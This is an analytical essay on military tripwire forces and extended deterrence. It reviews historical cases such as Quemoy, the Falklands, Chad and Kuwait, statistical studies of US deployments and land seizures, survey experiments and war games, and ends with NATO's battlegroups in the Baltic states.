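Secrecy removed the deterrent effect of the American advisers on the island of Quemoy. Chinese shelling killed two of them in September 1954. The United States had not disclosed the advisers' presence, so Mao probably did not know that the shelling put Americans at risk. Washington sent three aircraft carriers, but President Eisenhower rejected advice from most of his military chiefs to bomb the mainland.

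### Soldiers who died without a wider war

Critics of tripwires point to other American deaths that governments did not avenge with a larger war. In October 1941, two months before the United States entered the Second World War, German submarines attacked two American destroyers in the Atlantic and killed 126 men. The public did not demand war, naval recruitment fell by 15%, and President Franklin Roosevelt did not go to war over the deaths. He had already chosen to escalate after an earlier clash in which no American died, when he announced that the navy would shoot at German submarines in waters it was protecting.

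In Beirut in October 1983, a suicide bomber destroyed a barracks of American peacekeepers and killed 241 servicemen. President Ronald Reagan withdrew the force within months. In Mogadishu ten years later, Somali militiamen killed 18 Americans during a U.S. raid to capture a warlord's associates. President Bill Clinton sent reinforcements but set a date for leaving.

None of these forces was a tripwire in Slack's sense. The destroyers were escorting convoys in a war Germany was already fighting against Britain. The Marines in Beirut were trying to steady a country in civil war, and the troops in Somalia arrived to protect food deliveries and later began pursuing a militia leader. The United States had no ally's lost ground to recover in either place. The Beirut bomber's sponsors also hid their role, whereas Slack's mechanism depends on the attacker killing openly.

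The cases therefore rule out the simpler theory that soldiers' deaths are enough to bring a country into a war, but they do not refute his theory. The Greek losses in Cyprus also count against the simpler theory, and Britain's response in the Falklands shows that a government may fight without any such deaths. In Beirut, retaliation was unlikely to save anything the United States valued, so the penalty for doing nothing (K in the earlier example) would have had to justify a war almost by itself.

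A rival could also learn from Beirut that killing a garrison's soldiers through a proxy is safer than attacking them directly. Slack's theory allows for this, since it does not predict that a tripwire will stop violence the attacker can deny.

### Kuwait: a garrison that nobody sent

The United States had no garrison in Kuwait and no treaty to defend it when Iraq invaded in August 1990. April Glaspie, the American ambassador, had met Saddam Hussein a week earlier and apparently did not threaten him. Some analysts therefore regard Kuwait as a missed opportunity for deterrence.

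In *Deterring or Coercing Opponents in Crisis*, Davis and Arquilla (1991) of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, drew lessons from the war with Saddam. In a later study, *Extended Deterrence, Compellence and the "Old World Order"*, they argued that the United States must sometimes be ready to give unambiguous political and military warning as a crisis approaches. They thought this would require treaties with friendly states in vital regions. By that standard, Washington missed a chance to give such a warning in July 1990.

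CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, took the opposite view and found it hard to imagine any American action that would have deterred Saddam. *Iraq versus the United States*, which draws on Iraqi documents captured after the 2003 invasion, offers some support for this. Saddam and his lieutenants invaded Kuwait even though they expected the United States to oppose the invasion and respond in some way, and took its nuclear arsenal seriously.

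A few hundred American soldiers in Kuwait could have shown Saddam that the United States would respond to an invasion, but he already expected a response. To deter him, they would have had to convince him that the response would be a war large enough to drive him out. The prospect of American deaths might have made such a war seem more likely, but nobody can tell whether that would have been enough. Kuwait would also have had to admit the troops before the danger was obvious.

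Arquilla and Davis found that aggressors routinely underestimate what an opponent's navy can do through blockade, transport and bombardment. This is a serious problem for a tripwire that depends on distant reinforcements. Argentina had some reason to think a British fleet would not come, but it also had to judge what the fleet could do if it came.

### Conditions that recur

The table applies the four questions to each case. The entries on what rivals expected are the least certain, because several are inferred from the rival's behaviour.

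| Case | Could the rival go round the force? | Did it expect a serious response? | Defender's soldiers killed | What the defender did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falklands, 1982 | It captured the force without killing | No | None in the initial capture | Fought a war |
| French in Chad, 1983–84 | Yes, using rebels | Apparently | One pilot | Moved its line north and added aircraft |
| Greeks in Cyprus, 1974 | No | Yes, but one it could defeat | About 100 in August | Avoided war |
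| British at Nicosia airport, 1974 | Yes, by leaving the airport alone | Apparently | None | Threatened to shoot down aircraft |
| Americans around Taiwan, 1954–55 | At the Dachens, by waiting | Yes | Two advisers on Quemoy | Sent carriers |
| Atlantic destroyers, 1941 | Not a tripwire | Unclear | 126 in October | Stayed out of the war until December |
| Beirut, 1983 | Not a tripwire | Unclear | 241 | Withdrew |
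| Mogadishu, 1993 | Not a tripwire | Unclear | 18 | Reinforced, then withdrew |
| Kuwait, 1990 | No force present | Some response | None before the invasion | Fought a war |

The small forces that rivals took care to avoid had larger forces close behind them. France had troops and aircraft in neighbouring countries, Britain had bases on Cyprus itself, and the American destroyers had the Seventh Fleet. Greece had nothing comparable within reach. Britain did have a fleet that could retake the Falklands, but it was weeks away and Argentina did not expect Britain to use it.

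Even the forces that rivals avoided attacking protected little beyond the places where they stood. Libya's allies went around the French outposts, Mao waited for the American ships to leave, and Turkey took northern Cyprus without fighting the British. A small force works best where geography gives the rival few ways around it, as at Taiwan, where any invasion had to cross the strait that the destroyers patrolled.

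Small forces also seem to deter better when the rival already believes that the defender cares about the place. British offers to discuss sovereignty probably made the Falklands garrison a weaker deterrent, while Truman's public order made the American commitment to Taiwan clear. Chad fits this pattern less well. France had intervened there in 1978 but stood aside in 1980, and it spent the first days of August 1983 describing the conflict as a civil war. Gaddafi had little reason to expect French soldiers until they arrived, and their arrival seems to have changed his mind. But Mitterrand sent them into a country where Libya was already fighting, so the decision itself gave Gaddafi new evidence of French resolve, which a garrison that has spent years on a quiet frontier does not provide.

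## Statistics: troop deployments and the record of land seizures

The French outposts in Chad and the American ships off the Dachens suggest that a small force can sometimes hold a rival back, but a few cases can't show how often this happens. To estimate that, researchers need records of many frontiers over many years, including frontiers that stayed quiet and frontiers without foreign troops. Such records exist for American forces overseas since 1946 and for seizures of territory since 1918, but they are hard to interpret because governments do not choose at random where to send soldiers.

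### How a useful garrison can look useless

Suppose a defender has 200 frontiers, half dangerous and half calm. Over ten years, an ungarrisoned frontier has a 40% chance of being attacked if it is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is calm. A garrison halves either risk. The defender has 100 garrisons and sends 80 to dangerous frontiers.

| | Frontiers with a garrison | Attacks there | Frontiers without | Attacks there |
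|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| Calm | 20 | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 100 | 16 |

Garrisons have halved the risk of attack everywhere, but someone who saw only the totals would conclude that they do nothing or even attract attacks. This distortion, called the selection effect, arises because governments send forces to places already in danger. Comparing dangerous frontiers only with each other removes it. Of these, 20% of those with a garrison suffered an attack, compared with 40% of those without. But a researcher has to know which frontiers were dangerous, and the defender may have acted on warnings that no dataset records.

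The bias can also make garrisons look more effective than they are. If governments withdraw soldiers when they begin to fear for their safety, as Reiter argues, or build their bases in safe and convenient countries, the places with garrisons will tend to be peaceful whether or not the garrisons deter anyone.

### American forces since 1946

In *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, a RAND study for the US Army, Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020) tried to correct for selection. They estimated how likely each country was to receive American forces (its propensity score), based partly on how likely it was to be attacked, and used this estimate to make their comparisons fairer. They left out troops who were already fighting. They also paired each year's disputes with the forces present the year before, so that reinforcements sent just before a conflict would not appear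 to have caused it.

They studied militarised interstate disputes, which range from a threat of force to a full war. For pairs of states that could realistically fight each other, they used records running to 2010 of whether one had started a dispute with the other in a given year. They then looked at which American forces had been in or near the target country, giving less weight to forces farther away.

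| American forces | What went with them | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy ground forces (such as tanks and artillery) and air defence units | Fewer disputes, especially when the forces were in the region but not necessarily on the front line | The models cannot establish cause |
| Light ground forces inside the ally's borders | More disputes, minor and serious, but not more wars | The result relies heavily on Japan |
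| Air and naval forces | Little or no evidence of deterrence | The effects of mobile forces may be harder to measure |
| Forces sent during a crisis | Fewer crises that escalated | About two dozen cases, with no statistical correction for selection |

The light-force result bears most directly on tripwires, and at first sight it counts against them. Frederick and colleagues suggest that light troops may provoke a rival without being strong enough to deter it. The rival may instead be probing to see how the Americans will respond, or the two sides' forces may get in each other's way.

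This result does not establish whether tripwires work, because it relies on Japan and because "light" describes equipment, not numbers. A large light infantry force might be able to defend an island, while a single tank company on a plain could be a tripwire. The researchers also ran models that counted every deployment above a minimum size as equal, so that 10,000 light troops mattered as much as 100,000, and considered these alongside their other models when deciding how confident to be in each result. But even 10,000 troops is many times the size of some garrisons that theorists call tripwires.

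Geography also complicates the comparison between heavy and light forces. Between 1955 and 2014, the United States kept its overseas heavy ground forces mostly in Europe and its light ones mostly in East and Southeast Asia. The models account for alliances, territorial disputes and the balance of power. But if Europe was more peaceful for other reasons, they would overstate how well heavy forces deter and understate how well light forces do.

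Wars made up only 146 of the 2,056 observations of conflict, or about 7%, and none occurred between 2003 and 2010. With so few wars, it would be easy to miss a real effect in either direction, so the absence of extra wars does not show that light forces prevent them.

Heavy forces may deter a rival because they could overthrow its government, which has little to do with tripwires. Frederick and colleagues also studied a 1994 crisis with Iraq, for which they had a much fuller archive than for most cases. Saddam Hussein's government seems to have feared American ground forces more than air strikes for this reason. In the threshold model, such forces deter by raising C, the rival's loss if the defender intervenes. A few hundred soldiers could not threaten to overthrow a government, but they could make it more likely that an army would follow.

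Small and large forces may still work best together, as the cases of Chad and Taiwan suggest. Separate average effects for light troops inside a country and heavy troops nearby do not show what happens when a rival faces both.

### Forces sent during a crisis

About two-thirds of all international crises in the RAND data escalated to major clashes or war. Of the crises in which the United States sent forces while the crisis was under way, just over a quarter did. No crisis escalated that far after the United States sent ground forces, and only one did after it sent air forces.

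These differences are large, but selection could make the deployments look more effective than they were, and there were too few cases to adjust for it with propensity scores. Ground forces take a long time to move, so the United States generally sent them where it already had bases and a substantial presence. Rivals there may have been more cautious from the start. The United States may also have kept its soldiers out of the crises it thought most likely to escalate.

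Countries that received this help were no more likely to achieve their aims in the crisis than countries that did not. French troops had a similarly partial success in Chad. A crisis deployment also works only if the crisis lasts long enough for the troops to arrive, so Frederick and colleagues think it has limited value against a capable rival that seizes territory with little or no warning.

### Being there or being nearby

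The political scientists Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) reached almost the opposite conclusion about where troops should be. In their working paper *Being There*, they argued that troops on an ally's soil deter its rivals, while troops stationed nearby invite challenges. Nearby forces could go to several places, and someone still has to decide to send them. The ally may count on their help while the rival sees their absence as hesitation, and the rival may start a dispute to find out who is right.

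To separate this signal from military power, the paper measures how much priority Washington gave each ally by comparing yearly growth in spending on American military personnel there with growth in a wider budget. It describes that budget in one place as the whole federal budget and in another as all military personnel spending. If the wider budget does not change, a garrison that doubles in a year scores 100, whether it started with 500 troops or 50,000. The main models also account for the ally's strength relative to its rivals.

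The data cover 45 American allies between 1950 and 2001. The outcome is the share of an ally's rivals that started a dispute with it in a given year, which averaged 17%. When an ally's score was 100 points higher, the odds of a dispute were about 9% lower. When the score for nearby forces was higher by a similar amount, the odds were roughly three times as high.

The estimated effect of troops on an ally's soil is small unless spending on the garrison far outgrows the budget. The paper's chart shows the predicted rate of disputes falling from 25% to 9% as the score rises from −100 to 1,200. With a flat budget, a score of 1,200 means that spending on the garrison grew to thirteen times its previous level in one year. If it outgrew the budget by a more ordinary 20 points, the odds of a dispute would fall by less than 2%. One observation in the data scores above 140,000, as if ten soldiers had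 become about 14,000. A few such jumps could strongly influence the estimate.

Gartzke and Kagotani also ran a version that compares each ally mainly with itself in other years, which helps check for selection by removing lasting differences between dangerous and safe countries. The estimated benefit of troops on the ally's soil shrank only slightly but was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, while the harm from nearby forces remained. They prefer their original model, partly because most of the individual country effects were insignificant, but that is a weak reason to set the check aside, since those effects could still matter together. The check leaves the benefit of troops on the ally's soil uncertain, though it doesn't refute their claim.

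Gartzke and Kagotani's earlier paper, *Trust in Tripwires* (2016), examined why such troops deter. By their summary, American troops deterred mainly by showing how much Washington valued the ally, rather than by forcing the United States to intervene. In Fearon's terms, they worked more as a sunk cost than as a way of tying hands.

If this is right, a force that costs the defender little would deter poorly even if its deaths were sure to start a war, which is a problem for the standard theory of tripwires. A possible reply is that rivals look at what the defender gave up elsewhere, so a modest force can still be informative when budgets are tight. But *Being There* cannot separate the effect of spending from the effect of putting soldiers at risk. It calculates spending from troop numbers, so higher measured spending on a garrison always means more soldiers at risk.

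### Why the two studies disagree

The RAND study and *Being There* disagree about whether troops deter better inside an ally's borders or nearby. Differences in the outcomes they measure probably explain only a little of this, because both use militarised disputes, although only the RAND study separates minor disputes from serious ones.

The studies differ much more in how they measure deployments. An ally that has hosted 30,000 American troops for twenty years would have a large force every year in the RAND data, but would score about zero in *Being There* whenever its garrison grew no faster than the budget. A neighbour that went from 50 American soldiers to 500 would have a very small force in the RAND data, but one of the highest scores in the region in *Being There*. A long-standing garrison could therefore coincide with frequent disputes even if sending new troops tends to calm a rival.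 That would fit Libya's reaction when French troops arrived in Chad.

The studies also cover different sets of countries. Gartzke and Kagotani looked only at American allies that already had rivals, while the RAND team included many other pairs of states and corrected for where the United States tends to send troops. *Being There* did not make this correction, but it looked for signs that disputes were causing deployments and found none.

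Both studies give some support to the idea that forces deter less when a government can easily move them elsewhere. The RAND team found the clearest evidence of deterrence for heavy ground forces and the weakest for ships and aircraft. A tripwire force may also deter somewhat less, because a few hundred lightly equipped soldiers can leave much faster than an armoured division.

### Do land seizures avoid garrisons?

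Militarised disputes include many events that a tripwire is not meant to stop, such as threats and shows of force. Altman provides a more relevant count in *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), which lists 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, a little over one a year. States gained territory far less often by threatening a neighbour until it gave way, so a defender that waits for an ultimatum is likely to act too late.

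*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) found that before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. They have also increasingly chosen places with few people and no garrison.

Altman has since extended the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024 for his book *Taking Territory*, published this year. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from his former institute at Dartmouth, he finds that small seizures have persisted as large conquests have declined, and that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. A rival that tries to avoid war therefore does not always succeed.

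The shift in land seizures towards places without garrisons supports the case for tripwires if even weak garrisons keep rivals away. A state that can take an empty island can usually overpower thirty soldiers on it. If it leaves a garrisoned island alone, it probably fears what would happen after it killed the soldiers.

But there are other reasons why rivals might mostly seize undefended places. Governments tend to put soldiers where they care most, so a rival may avoid those places because the owner would fight for them anyway. Some garrisons may also be denial forces, strong enough to stop a seizure themselves. An empty place is also easier to take and hold because nobody there will resist.

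The share of seizures that hit undefended places also depends on how many disputed places have garrisons. Suppose that 80 of 100 disputed places have none, and that rivals seize ten places, eight of them undefended. Then 80% of seizures hit undefended places, but rivals are not avoiding garrisons, because they seize one in ten places with or without one. The share could also rise over time because more of the remaining disputes are about uninhabited islands and empty strips of border.

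If governments put garrisons in the places they expect to lose, those places should suffer more seizures than others. This selection effect would make a low rate of seizure there stronger evidence that garrisons deter. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare places that rivals seized with similar places that they left alone, and ideally follow the same places before and after soldiers arrived.

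Even then, most of the garrisons in such data are presumably the owner's own troops, so the data are evidence about states defending themselves and only indirectly about extended deterrence. Altman counted 36 seizures of islands between 1918 and 2018. Only the seizure of the Falklands led to a war, and no third party fired a shot to defend any of the victims. That should make a rival doubt an outside power's promise to protect an island. But the count leaves out any island that a rival left alone because it believed an outside power would fight, so it cannot show that such promises are worthless.

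The rival's motives also matter. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of territory largely fails to explain the seizures since 1945. States often seize land as a public display, and officers hoping to advance their careers may be the ones who propose it. An officer who wants an easy success has good reason to prefer undefended land to land with a garrison. But if he wants a reputation for daring, a small garrison may not deter him, and his government may not have weighed the risk of war as carefully as the theory assumes.

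Altman's results are easier to reconcile with the RAND finding on light troops than *Being There* is, because Altman counts land seizures and the RAND study counts disputes. Soldiers on a tense frontier give a rival someone to threaten, and an exchange of fire between patrols counts as a dispute even if no land changes hands. A garrison could therefore cause several disputes while preventing a seizure. The RAND data would count those disputes against the garrison, while the frontier would be absent from Altman's data.

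## Experiments: surveys and war games

Historical records make it hard to separate the effect of a garrison from the effect of the danger that led a government to send it. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning respondents to read different versions of an imaginary crisis, for example with and without American troops. In a large sample, the two groups will otherwise be similar, so a clear difference in their answers is probably due to the troops. The drawback is a lack of realism, since respondents' answers can't start a war or put them in danger.

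Most of these experiments test whether attacks on soldiers make the public at home want to fight. In 1910, the French general Ferdinand Foch took for granted that they would. Asked for the smallest British force that would be of practical help, he answered "a single British soldier", and promised to take good care that the man was killed. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) contrast this story with decades of opinion research that found casualties usually lower support for a war, and that the first few can lower it sharply. The deaths of a garrison's soldiers could therefore push opinion either way.

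### Troops who are present but unharmed

The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested whether the presence of troops makes people more willing to intervene (*How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?*, Good Authority, 2018). They recruited 1,200 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. Musgrave and Ward varied 15 characteristics of the scenarios at random, a method called conjoint analysis, to estimate the effect of each one separately.

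| Change in the scenario | Approximate change in support for intervention |
|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim country, compared with none | +3 points |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there, compared with none | +3 points |
| The victim has an alliance treaty with the United States | +5 points |
| The UN Security Council approves | +5 points |
| Even odds of success, compared with near certainty | −6 points |
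| Probable failure, compared with near certainty of success | −15 points |
| Several thousand US casualties expected, compared with several hundred | −8 points |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected, compared with several hundred | −17 points |

A few thousand troops had about the same effect on support as tens of thousands. This fits the idea that extra battalions add little to a tripwire, but the effect was small at either size. If the effects add up, a garrison and a treaty together raise support by about 8 points, and the prospect of more than 10,000 casualties lowers it by about twice as much. Musgrave and Ward concluded that Americans might not be eager to fight in Korea, where analysts expected a new war to be very bloody.

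The results also support Poast and Reiter's worry about quick seizures. The odds of success and the expected casualties influenced respondents most, and both get worse once a rival has fortified the ground it captured.

A three-point difference in public support is not equivalent to a three-point difference in p in the threshold model, because a government can fight without majority support or stay out despite having it. The experiment also left out an attack on the troops, which is the central event in the theory. The troops in its scenarios could easily have been drawn into the fighting, but had not been attacked.

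### Troops who are attacked

In a preprint, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), Musgrave and Ward found that reading about an attack on troops overseas made Americans only modestly more willing to escalate. Their journal article, *The Tripwire Effect* (2023), combines a conjoint experiment with a vignette experiment, in which respondents read a short story about a crisis. It concludes that the effect is, at best, far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

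The preprint also examines why attacks raised support. People might want revenge on the attacker, or they might fear that their country would look weak if it did nothing. The answers fitted the revenge explanation better.

That is a problem for tripwire theory, because a few days of bombing might satisfy a desire for revenge, whereas a public worried about its country's reputation has more reason to insist that the government keep its promise to the ally. The desire for revenge may also fade during the months that Slack allows a strong defender to build up its forces. A survey measures how people feel minutes after reading about an attack, so it is weak evidence of how they would feel once the army was ready.

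### The death of one pilot

Dafoe and his co-authors found a much larger reaction to a smaller loss. In February 2016 they gave 1,761 Mechanical Turk respondents a scenario in which the United States and China disagreed about America's right to conduct military operations in the East China Sea. One group read nothing more. The others each read about one incident:

- China shot down an American plane, killing the pilot.
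- A Chinese plane made several close passes and hit an American plane, killing the American pilot.
- A Chinese plane made the same passes and narrowly missed.
- An American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm during a routine exercise.

The next table compares the people who read about the shooting with those who read about no incident.

| Respondents willing to | No incident | Plane shot down |
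|---|---|---|
| Use force to assert American claims | 40% | 64% |
| Accept at least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Accept some economic costs | 57% | 66% |
| Accept some military deaths | 27% | 38% |
| Accept more than 3,000 American military deaths | 5% | 7% |
| Accept any risk of war, however high | 3% | 6% |

The shooting could have changed people's minds by showing that China was more hostile than they had thought. Comparing the collision with the near miss separates this effect from that of the death itself, because the Chinese pilot behaved the same way in both and only luck decided whether the planes touched. Respondents judged China's intentions and capabilities about the same in the two versions, but 58% would use force after the collision, against 46% after the near miss. Their tolerance for military deaths and for the risk of war did not clearly rise. The death in the storm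 had no detectable effect on any measure, so respondents were reacting to a death caused by another country's aggressive behaviour, not simply to the loss of a serviceman.

A rival that crowds an outpost with ships and aircraft may hope to pass off a fatal collision as an accident, but the experiment suggests that the public could still want a forceful response. An earlier experiment in China gave similar results, so a collision that killed a Chinese pilot might harden opinion there too.

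Several differences could explain why this effect was much larger than the one Musgrave and Ward found. Dafoe's respondents were defending their own country's claims rather than defending a foreign country. They read about one striking incident rather than a list of 15 competing details, and they were not told how many people a war would kill.

The bottom rows of the table suggest that the findings are more compatible than they look. After a single death, many more people wanted to use force, but hardly any would accept thousands of deaths. A tripwire can work with a public like that if the rival fears even a limited response, but it works less well if recovering the ally's territory would take a long and bloody war.

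### Disapproval of a leader and demand for war

Even an angry public may not want its government to fight. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, the public disapproval a leader faces for making a threat and then backing down. In its scenario, one country invaded another, and the American president threatened to push the invader out but then let the invasion succeed. In some versions the president escalated further before giving up, and in the most severe one 20 Americans had died. Disapproval rose with the level of escalation.

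Tomz compared presidents who backed down with presidents who had stayed out from the start. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011) points out that he did not compare backing down with going to war, so his result does not show that 20 deaths would force a president into war. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of voters would approve of a president who stayed out, 45% of one who made a threat and then backed down, and 35% of one who went to war. Backing down would lower the president's approval by 15 points, but it would still be 10 points higher than if the president had gone to war.

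Voters can also disapprove of backing down without wanting a war. Some may think the president should never have made the threat or put the soldiers in danger. They would punish him for the deaths but still want the survivors brought home.

A British experiment complicates Tomz's result. In *Audience Costs Among the British Public*, Davies and Johns (2013) found that escalating first did not increase public disapproval of a prime minister who then backed down. A limited use of force tended to reduce disapproval, because respondents saw it as a more consistent strategy than making a threat and doing nothing. Reactions also depended strongly on the type of crisis, so neither result may hold for every garrison.

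If the British result carries over to a destroyed garrison, a reluctant leader could order one round of air strikes, declare that the attacker had been punished for the soldiers' deaths, and stop. However, Davies and Johns also found that politically engaged people disapproved more strongly of failed bluffs. A leader who failed to act might therefore lose votes at the next election even if most of the public no longer cared.

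### Losing a machine instead of a crew

If people respond to deaths, a defender that replaces patrols with drones should face less pressure to retaliate when it loses a drone. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He ran versions of the same war game with groups of national security professionals, whose side lost either a crewed aircraft or a drone. The groups that lost a drone chose more restrained responses.

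The same thing had happened in a real crisis in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off a planned air strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But presidents can also hold back after a death. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. As Dafoe and colleagues recount, President Kennedy resisted his commanders' pressure to strike back and offered Khrushchev a deal.

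Drones can watch a frontier as well as a patrol can, and for longer, so they can serve as an alarm. They do much less to commit the defender to respond. A rival that shoots one down may be testing the defender while keeping losses tolerable for both sides. This helps avoid war, but it also makes a drone a better target for salami tactics than an outpost with soldiers in it.

### What reassures an ally

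Lin-Greenberg has nevertheless recommended drones as a way to support allies. *Rethinking Reassurance*, which he wrote with the political scientist Brian Blankenship, discusses a Polish proposal for a permanent American base, which its supporters called Fort Trump. They argue that an ally may fear that a president who dislikes foreign commitments will withdraw a few vulnerable soldiers when a crisis begins. The president would have less reason to withdraw drones or ships with air defences, because fewer American lives would be at risk.

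The war game measured what players did after losing an aircraft, while the argument about allies concerns whether the force will still be there when the fighting starts, so the two are compatible. A defender may have to choose between a force it is likely to leave in place and one whose loss is likely to provoke it to respond.

Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg's "Trivial Tripwires?" (2022) compares tripwires with fighting forces (such as a permanent base or a large ground deployment), transient demonstrations and offshore presences. The four types differ in how much resolve they signal and how much military capability they provide. The evidence came largely from surveys of defence experts in the Baltics and Central Europe, who felt safest with fighting forces.

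Former senior policymakers from the Baltic states similarly told the two researchers that they valued having American soldiers at risk, but many wanted this combined with weapons that could counter Russian air power and strengthen their own armies. One former Estonian official thought such weapons made tripwire forces more effective.

An ally's feeling of safety is weak evidence about deterrence, however, because the ally and the rival care about different things. Suppose a small garrison makes the rival 90% sure that an invasion would bring in a powerful coalition, which would need a year to liberate the country. The rival may well decide not to attack, but the ally could still be anxious, because its people would spend a year under occupation if deterrence failed. The ally might prefer an armoured brigade that protected its capital, even if the coalition worried the rival more.

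The opposite error is also possible. Allies might feel comforted by a visible base that the rival expects to destroy in the first hour of a war. They also have reason to ask for more protection than they need to feel safe, since another country pays for much of it.

The China specialist Mastro, in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, doubts that the European findings apply to Asian allies. She argues that whether a deployment is a tripwire depends on the danger to the troops, not their number, and that a force's capability can be judged only against the enemy's. She also disputes the claim that temporary operations in Asia carry little risk and therefore signal little resolve. Her point about capability is clearly right, as the American landing in Lebanon illustrated, so respondents asked about a battalion have to imagine its opponent if the survey doesn't specify one.

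### The Baltic war game

War games, unlike opinion surveys, can examine whether the defender has time to respond. Between 2014 and 2015, David Shlapak and Michael Johnson of RAND ran a series of games in which Russia invaded the Baltic states. They reported the results in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (2016). Military and civilian experts played both sides. In every game, Russian forces reached the outskirts of at least one of the Estonian and Latvian capitals, Tallinn and Riga, within 60 hours.

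Shlapak and Johnson assumed that NATO would have about a week's warning, enough to assemble roughly 12 mostly light battalions against about 22 Russian battalions with far more armour and artillery. Once the capitals had fallen, NATO would have had to choose between a costly counter-offensive, a nuclear threat, and accepting defeat. They estimated that about seven brigades, three of them heavily armoured and all ready to fight at the start, could prevent such a rapid defeat if they had enough air and artillery support.

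The game is good evidence that the forces NATO could have gathered at the time were not a denial force. It is weaker evidence against tripwires, because a tripwire isn't meant to hold a capital. The game also shows how little time NATO might have had to respond before it faced a fait accompli. Poast and Reiter think the prospect of a fait accompli tempts an attacker, and a rival that could finish in 60 hours might hope to do so before the allied governments agreed on a response.

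The 60-hour figure depends on the forces, warning time and rules that the designers chose. Russia's failure to capture Kyiv in 2022 suggests that its army might not advance as smoothly as the players' counters did. The comparison is imperfect, since Ukraine had a much larger army than Estonia and Latvia and far more room to retreat. The recommendation of seven brigades is also uncertain, because Russia could respond to a larger NATO force by enlarging its own.

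Critics such as the military analyst Michael Kofman made a more basic objection. The game started with a Russian attack, so it could not show why Moscow would choose a war with NATO or how likely that was. A state may be able to invade without wanting to. Soviet forces could presumably have overrun West Berlin in a few days, but Poast and Reiter conclude from declassified records that Moscow never intended to attack it.

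### The rival's own forecast

For the same reason, the RAND game could not measure deterrence. The scenario required the players on the Russian side to invade, so they could not be deterred. A designer could let them choose, and some would surely hold back, but they would be Western experts guessing what a Russian leader would do, with nothing to lose if they guessed wrong.

The survey experiments ask citizens of the defending country how they would react, but deterrence depends on what the rival's leaders expect that country's government to do, which can be very different. Suppose that killing a garrison's soldiers would raise public support for war by 20 points, but the rival thinks it would lower support by 20. The garrison would then make an attack look safer to the rival while making war more likely.

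Some Chinese officers may hold such a belief. Poast and Reiter quote a leading Chinese admiral as saying in 2018 that the United States most feared taking casualties. He may have been trying to intimidate Americans rather than describing what his government expected, and an experiment with American respondents can't show which. The closest evidence on that question still comes from documents such as Mao's August 1954 order about the American ships near the Dachens.

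## Current deployments: the Baltic states, the South China Sea, Greenland and Ukraine

Researchers do not yet have archival evidence of what the leaders of Russia, China or the United States expect from the small forces that other governments have deployed to deter them. Judgments about these deployments rest on rivals' actions and public statements, which are weaker evidence than an order like Mao's.

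### The Baltic states: from battalions towards brigades

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO in 2004, but for 13 years the alliance kept no standing ground force there. In 2016, two years after Russia seized Crimea, NATO agreed to send a battlegroup (a reinforced battalion of about 1,000 soldiers) to each of the three countries and to Poland. The battlegroups arrived in 2017. Britain leads the one in Estonia, Canada the one in Latvia and Germany the one in Lithuania. Several other members contribute soldiers to each, so Russia could not attack one without killing people from many countries.

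According to an Atlantic Council analysis, NATO designed its forces in the Baltic states to remove any doubt that allied troops would be present on the first day of a crisis. *Strengthening Deterrence Against Russia's Conventional Attack of Latvia, Lithuania, and Estonia* (Howard, 2026) calls them tripwire units, meant to buy time for a reaction force of 200,000 that would need ten to thirty days to arrive. Petr Pavel, the Czech president and a former head of NATO's military committee, has warned that Russia could take the Baltic states in two days, which is close to the 60 hours in RAND's war game. Russia would then have at least a week to dig in before the reaction force arrived. Howard, a graduate student in defence studies, adds that Russia could threaten to use nuclear weapons against anyone who tried to push it out.

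NATO knew about this gap in 2017 and accepted it. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed the allies' view of how much harm it could do. In June of that year Kaja Kallas, then Estonia's prime minister, complained that NATO's plans would let her country be overrun and liberate it after 180 days. By then, investigators had found that Russian soldiers killed civilians during a month's occupation of Bucha, a town near Kyiv. Even if Moscow fully believed that NATO would come, the plan would be intolerable to the people who had to wait under occupation.

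The invasion also made Russia look more like a determined rival, and tripwires work least well against determined rivals. NATO agreed at its 2022 Madrid summit to enlarge the battlegroups to brigades where needed, and declared at its 2023 Vilnius summit that it was ready to defend every inch of its territory.

The change is only partly complete. Howard estimates that each Baltic state hosts 3,000 to 5,000 allied soldiers. Germany is building up a brigade in Lithuania and plans for it to reach about 5,000 people by the end of 2027, and Canada leads a multinational brigade in Latvia. Three allied brigades would still be fewer than half the seven that RAND's designers thought necessary, though the Baltic armies have been growing too. Even the fortifications depend on warning. Howard describes the Baltic Defence Line, a planned belt of obstacles along the border, as almost bare in peacetime,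 because soldiers would bring the equipment out of nearby storage only when an attack seemed imminent.

Russia did not invade the Baltic states in the 13 years before the battlegroups arrived, and it has not done so since, so the absence of an invasion can't show that the troops deterred one. Russia has continued to take smaller steps that a battalion in barracks can do little about. In May 2024 Russian border guards removed buoys that Estonia had placed in the Narva river to mark the boundary, and in September 2025 three Russian fighter jets spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace.

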